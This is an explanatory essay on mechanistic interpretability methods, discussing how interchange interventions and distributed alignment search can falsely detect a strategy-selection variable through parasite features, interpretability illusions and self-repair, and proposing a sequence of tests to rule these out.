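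The circles could explain similar patterns. A neuron that responds to one point on the period-10 circle would look like a heuristic for a certain last digit. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation, since their periods all divide 100.

Other heuristics are harder to explain this way. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8. The numbers 100 and 200 occupy the same points on all four circles, but only 200 is divisible by 8, so the neuron would need to combine the circles with information from the straight line or from somewhere else.

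An intervention on GPT-J could test how the helix and the heuristics are related. While the network processes 47 + 36, a researcher could rotate the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the sum's helix so that they represent a last digit of 4 instead of 3, without changing the rest of the helix. If neurons for results that end in 4 then respond and the answer changes to 84, those neurons probably read from the helix, and the two accounts describe successive steps of one mechanism.

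If the neurons continue to respond as they do for 83, they must get the last digit from somewhere else. The network would then have two sources for the same digit, which now give different values. A researcher could compare the scores of 83 and 84 to see whether both sources contribute to the answer or only one does. If only one does, and which one varies from prompt to prompt, that would be a reason to look for a selection variable.

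## When a test finds a selection variable that the network does not use

A search for a selection variable can succeed in a network that has none. Informative pairs reveal an inert alignment, because swapping a part of the network that has no effect never changes the answer. But a swap can change the answer exactly as the gated model predicts without showing how the network normally works. *Parasite Features* explains how this happens.

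### How an alignment joins two unrelated directions

A parasite feature combines two directions in a network's activations. The first separates the inputs into two groups, and the second changes the output when a researcher moves the activations along it. The first normally has no influence on the second, but a learned alignment can link them, so that an intervention turns a difference between two inputs along the first direction into a change in the activations along the second.

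The paper illustrates this with a language model that correctly continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". The researchers imagine adding a neuron that holds −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Because this neuron has no outgoing connections, the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. Someone could then propose an absurd high-level model in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

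For illustration, let the first coordinate of the activations be the gender neuron and the second a direction that controls the verb, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The base "the man next to the counter" is at (−1, −1) and the source "the woman next to the counter" is at (1, −1). An invertible linear alignment can read the difference between them along one direction r and write it along another direction w:

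$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\, w$$

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the difference is 2 and the new state is (−1, −1) + 2 · (1, 1) = (1, 1). The model now continues with "are". Nothing in the model reads the gender neuron, but the swap makes gender appear to control the verb.

In DAS, r and w are the same vector of length one, which limits how far an intervention can move the base. The diagonal direction would only move it to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. But if the gender neuron's values were −2 and 2, the same direction would move the base from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the verb would change. DAS can therefore find parasites too, if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart.

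*Parasite Features* includes a theorem that states when a suitable linear alignment must exist. It has three conditions:

- Some direction steers the output. Far enough to one side the network always shows one behaviour, and far enough to the other side it always shows the other.
- Some other direction separates the two groups of inputs, with a gap between them.
- The groups are compact and far apart. A swap between groups can then push any state past the steering threshold, while a swap within a group pushes none across it.

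The two directions may be perpendicular and may concern unrelated subjects. If the conditions hold, the alignment matches the high-level model on every pair of inputs. A second theorem, for the rotations that DAS uses, has stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify a difference.

### The carry in two-digit addition

The hypothesis about gender and verb number is obviously silly, but researchers had taken the paper's other main example seriously. A benchmark for interpretability methods proposes that language models add two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether the units digits produce a carry. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If a model uses this variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer to 81.

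The researchers could not find this variable in Llama3.1-8B with rotations alone. They then tried a slightly more flexible alignment, which rotates the activations, applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates and swaps one of them. They trained it on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. In layer 20, the swaps moved answers up or down by 10 as the carry hypothesis predicts.

They then removed the two-dimensional subspace that this alignment had found. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the aligned subspace may have a slight effect. But about 45% of random pairs of units digits produce a carry, so if this subspace had held the only record of the carry, removing it should have caused far more errors.

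The researchers also moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with a carry were separated from prompts without one along one diagonal, but all of them lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal. When the researchers repeated this in another model with a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a subject, singular prompts lay where the model produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lay where it produces plural verbs.

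As a further control, the researchers trained the same kind of alignment to use the carry to move the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Every version scored at least 96.6%. It is implausible that Llama subtracts 7 when there is no carry, so a high score for moving the answer by 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses the carry variable. Llama could still represent the carry elsewhere, or in a form that a linear alignment can't capture.

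### Why a gate is easy to imitate

*Parasite Features* does not test selection variables, but its theorem and experiments suggest that a test could find one that the network does not use. A gated model with two branches has the form that the theorem requires. Its rule g sorts the inputs into two groups, and swapping S replaces one branch's answer with the other's. An alignment needs only two things to imitate the gate: a signal that sorts the inputs the same way and a direction that produces the change in output. Useful rules are simple properties of the input, such as the size of X, which a network may well represent for other reasons.

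In the carry case, an alignment could easily be mistaken for a gate. A researcher might propose that Llama has a quick branch, which ignores carries, and a careful branch, which handles them. S would select the quick branch only if the units digits add up to less than 10, so the network would make no mistakes. Swapping S from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should make the quick branch process the second sum and give 81. The carry hypothesis predicts the same answer, so the subspace that Llama does not need would look like a strategy-selection variable on these pairs.

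The opposite swap distinguishes the two hypotheses. The gated model predicts 29, because the careful branch would still add 18 and 11 correctly, while the carry hypothesis predicts 39. Researchers should therefore also test swaps that change the value of S but, according to the gated model, do not change the answer.

A parasite works less well when the branches disagree by varying amounts. In the earlier example, branch 2 stores any partial sum above 16 as 16, so its total can be too low by 1, 2, 3 or 4. A direction that always lowers the total by 1 would be right for only 4 of the 10 combinations of Y and Z on which the branches disagree. It would also make the total wrong when the branches agree.

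A more troublesome kind of false selection variable could combine a real switch with a wrong rule for how the network sets it. Minder and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a language model answers from its prompt or from its own knowledge. An alignment might combine this direction with one that separates prompts about European cities from other prompts. Swapping the value along the combined direction would change the source of the answer, although the model doesn't normally choose its source by continent.

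### How much freedom an alignment should have

A test is more likely to find a variable that the network does not use when the alignment is more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment can be any reversible function, any network can be matched to any algorithm under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, no layer may give two inputs the same representation, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task.

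For a network that adds three numbers correctly and meets these assumptions, the theorem applies to a gated model with a threshold at X = 5, one with a threshold at X = 3, and one that assigns inputs to branches at random. A perfect score with an unrestricted alignment is therefore not evidence for any one of these models over the others.

Sutter and colleagues also tested some networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two people and has to name the one who receives something from the other. Randomly initialised models reached an IIA of 100% even though they hadn't learned to find the recipient, so the alignment must have supplied much of the computation.

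Keeping the alignment linear is a reasonable precaution. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, which had 410 million parameters, the scores of linear alignments roughly followed the model's performance during training. But a linear search may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for how much flexibility to allow.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example that shows why. A circuit for hierarchical equality stores whether the objects in the first pair are the same. It also stores the final answer, which it computes from all four objects at once, but it never stores whether the objects in the second pair are the same. This can be worked out from the two stored values, so a researcher can redescribe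 the circuit's states and obtain a perfect match with an algorithm that checks each pair separately.

A fit with one gated model therefore doesn't exclude another with a different rule, or a model without S.

Interventions can also put a network into states it never reaches by itself. *Parasite Features* summarises work by Grant and colleagues (2025), who divide departures from normal activity into harmless ones and ones that activate hidden pathways and change the network's behaviour. A parasite belongs to the second group, although its steering direction may be active on other inputs.

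A test of S has to give it values that conflict with the input. Those combinations never occur naturally, so rejecting every alignment that produces an unusual state would also reject genuine selection variables. The researcher has to show instead that the swap acts through a part of the network that also makes the choice on ordinary inputs.

### Is an unused pathway an illusion?

Researchers disagree about whether such pathways should count as errors of the method. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a similar effect an interpretability illusion. One of its examples is a network that copies a number x. The network's three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant.

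Let the base be 1 and the source 5. A swap along the diagonal between the first two units changes their values from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2. The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the source's number. The swap reads x from a unit that does not affect the output and writes it into a unit that is always zero on ordinary inputs.

To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next layer's weights map to zero, then repeated the swap to see how much of its effect remained. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the third unit, which does carry the number to the output. Swapping that unit gives 5, but after the removal the output is only 1.8, so a fifth of the effect remains. For the suspicious diagonal, two fifths remains, so in this network the test favors the wrong explanation.

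Wu and colleagues conclude that these effects reflect the geometry of representations. A network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and a useful direction can overlap with those ignored directions. Wu and colleagues also consider evidence of hidden causal pathways interesting in its own right.

Their objection holds against that particular test, but it doesn't justify a parasitic selection variable. *Parasite Features* argues that the network doesn't connect the two directions in normal operation, which can be true even if later layers use both. A claim about S describes how the network chooses between branches on ordinary inputs, so a pathway that is active only when a researcher intervenes can't support it.

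Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever a suitable match between the two exists, even a complicated one. They think such a match is useful because researchers can learn from it how to control the network. But they argue that it explains the network's success only if it also helps predict how the network will behave on new inputs or after further training.

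They also discuss three conditions for a part of a system to represent something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A parasite meets the first condition but not the second. The third condition suggests a way to test S without a swap. Some ordinary inputs with X = 5, which the rule assigns to branch 1, may happen to produce an activation that looks like S = 2. If the network uses branch 2 on those inputs, it is following the activation rather than the rule. If it still uses branch 1, the activation probably doesn't control the choice of branch.

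### When damage looks like a change of strategy

A network can also change its method because a researcher has damaged it. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed a component of a language model, later components could partly compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. Makelov and colleagues warn that such backups, which are ordinarily dormant, can make an important component seem unimportant.

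Researchers can mistake this kind of self-repair for a selection variable. A backup branch that takes over when a researcher disrupts $P_{XY}$ changes the algorithm, but only in response to the damage. A gate would choose between intact branches, and would choose branch 2 on some undisturbed runs. The researcher should therefore swap S while leaving both partial sums in place, and check which branch the network uses on undisturbed runs with X above 5.

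Self-repair can also hide a genuine selection variable. If a researcher removes S in one layer, a later layer might recompute the size of X and restore the choice. *Parasite Features* acknowledges this possibility in the carry case, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof that Llama doesn't use the subspace. One remedy is to hold the suspected backups at their values from the undamaged run, so that the removal can't change them.

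### A sequence of tests for S

No single experiment rules out all of these rival explanations, but a researcher can combine several, starting with the easiest to run. Each one rules out an explanation that could have passed the earlier experiments.

The search should begin with only informative pairs, to exclude inert alignments. The researcher should separately score swaps that are supposed to leave the answer unchanged, as with the careful branch and 18 + 11. It also helps to train alignments of the same size for false targets, such as lowering the total by 7 when S changes. If these alignments score as well as the real hypothesis, the real hypothesis's high score is only weak evidence that it is correct.

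A false S that only shifts the answer can pass this first step. Joint interventions are harder to pass, because S has to determine which partial sum the output depends on. Suppose a network always adds X and Y first, and a false S lowers its total by 1. The base is (4, 2, 8), S comes from (9, 1, 1), and $P_{XY}$ = 12 comes from (3, 9, 5). The gated model predicts 14, because S selects branch 2, which ignores $P_{XY}$. The network with the false S returns 12 + 8 − 1 = 19. These tests also exclude a subspace that carries the source's finished total, but they don't exclude a false rule attached to a genuine switch.

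The researcher then removes the aligned subspace, for example by replacing its activations with their average, and compares the result with removals of random subspaces of the same size. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because, if both branches add correctly, the network can lose S and still get every total right. The researcher instead swaps partial sums after the removal to see which one the output depends on. If the network still uses branch 1 for small X and branch 2 for large X, it doesn't need the subspace to choose between them, unless a backup has restored the choice. If it used only one branch all along, the proposed rule was false. A change of branch after the removal is better evidence that the network uses S, but general damage could also cause it, so the researcher should check that both partial sums remain usable.

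Testing on new inputs rules out alignments that have memorised their training examples. In the task about two people, the nonlinear alignments of Sutter and colleagues failed when tested on names that had not appeared in training. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. That direction only had to return the source's answer, which the activations at some point in any network can provide.

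To test a subspace found for S, the researcher can leave some values of X out of the search and use them as sources later. The same subspace should also control branch variables that played no part in training. Suppose the search used only partial sums as branch variables. The researcher can then change the stored value of Z from 8 to 5 on (4, 2, 8), while holding $P_{YZ}$ at 10. The total should become 6 + 5 = 11 if S = 1, but stay at 4 + 10 = 14 if S = 2. If the subspace passes without further training, the researcher has used it to predict something new about the computation.

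Testing an alignment on new inputs doesn't by itself rule out parasites. The carry alignment, for example, worked on held-out sums. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* used the topic of a review, entertainment or food, to steer Llama's judgement of whether the review was positive. When the alignment was tested on words that hadn't appeared in training, swaps between topics still made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative.

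The next step compares the gated model with its simpler competitors. Swapping partial sums on new inputs, with nothing else changed, tests the rule g, which the partitioned model shares. If these swaps fail, the rule may belong to a parasite. If they succeed, only swaps that make S conflict with the input can favour the gated model. Those swaps rule out a network that tests the size of X separately in each branch, as long as swapping the subspace does not also change X.

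To check for a graded mixture, the researcher can move the activations in small steps from a typical value for S = 1 to a typical value for S = 2 and measure how strongly each partial sum affects the scores at every step. In a gated model, one partial sum should stop affecting the scores as the other starts to, and the activations from ordinary inputs should fall on either side of this change. If both partial sums affect the scores on individual ordinary inputs, the network is a graded mixture.

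Finally, the procedure needs to be tested on networks for which the researcher already knows the answer. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, can produce such networks. In a reversal of DAS, the researcher chooses a part of the network in advance and adjusts the weights until swaps there produce the outputs the high-level model predicts.

To train a gate that selects between the two orders of addition, the researcher has to include joint interventions, because swapping S alone never changes the total. The researcher should also train comparison networks that always add X and Y first, test X separately in each branch, or blend the two partial sums. Adding an unused neuron for the size of X to some of these networks could let a test find a parasite, a selection variable that the network doesn't use. Someone who doesn't know which network is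 which can then run the tests.

If the tests report a gate in the comparison networks, they are too permissive. If they miss a gate that was trained into a network, a failed search in a language model is weak evidence that S is absent. This trial rules out procedures that can't tell the alternatives apart under known conditions, but error rates may differ in a large language model, where a gate might be spread over several layers or share its activations with many other variables.
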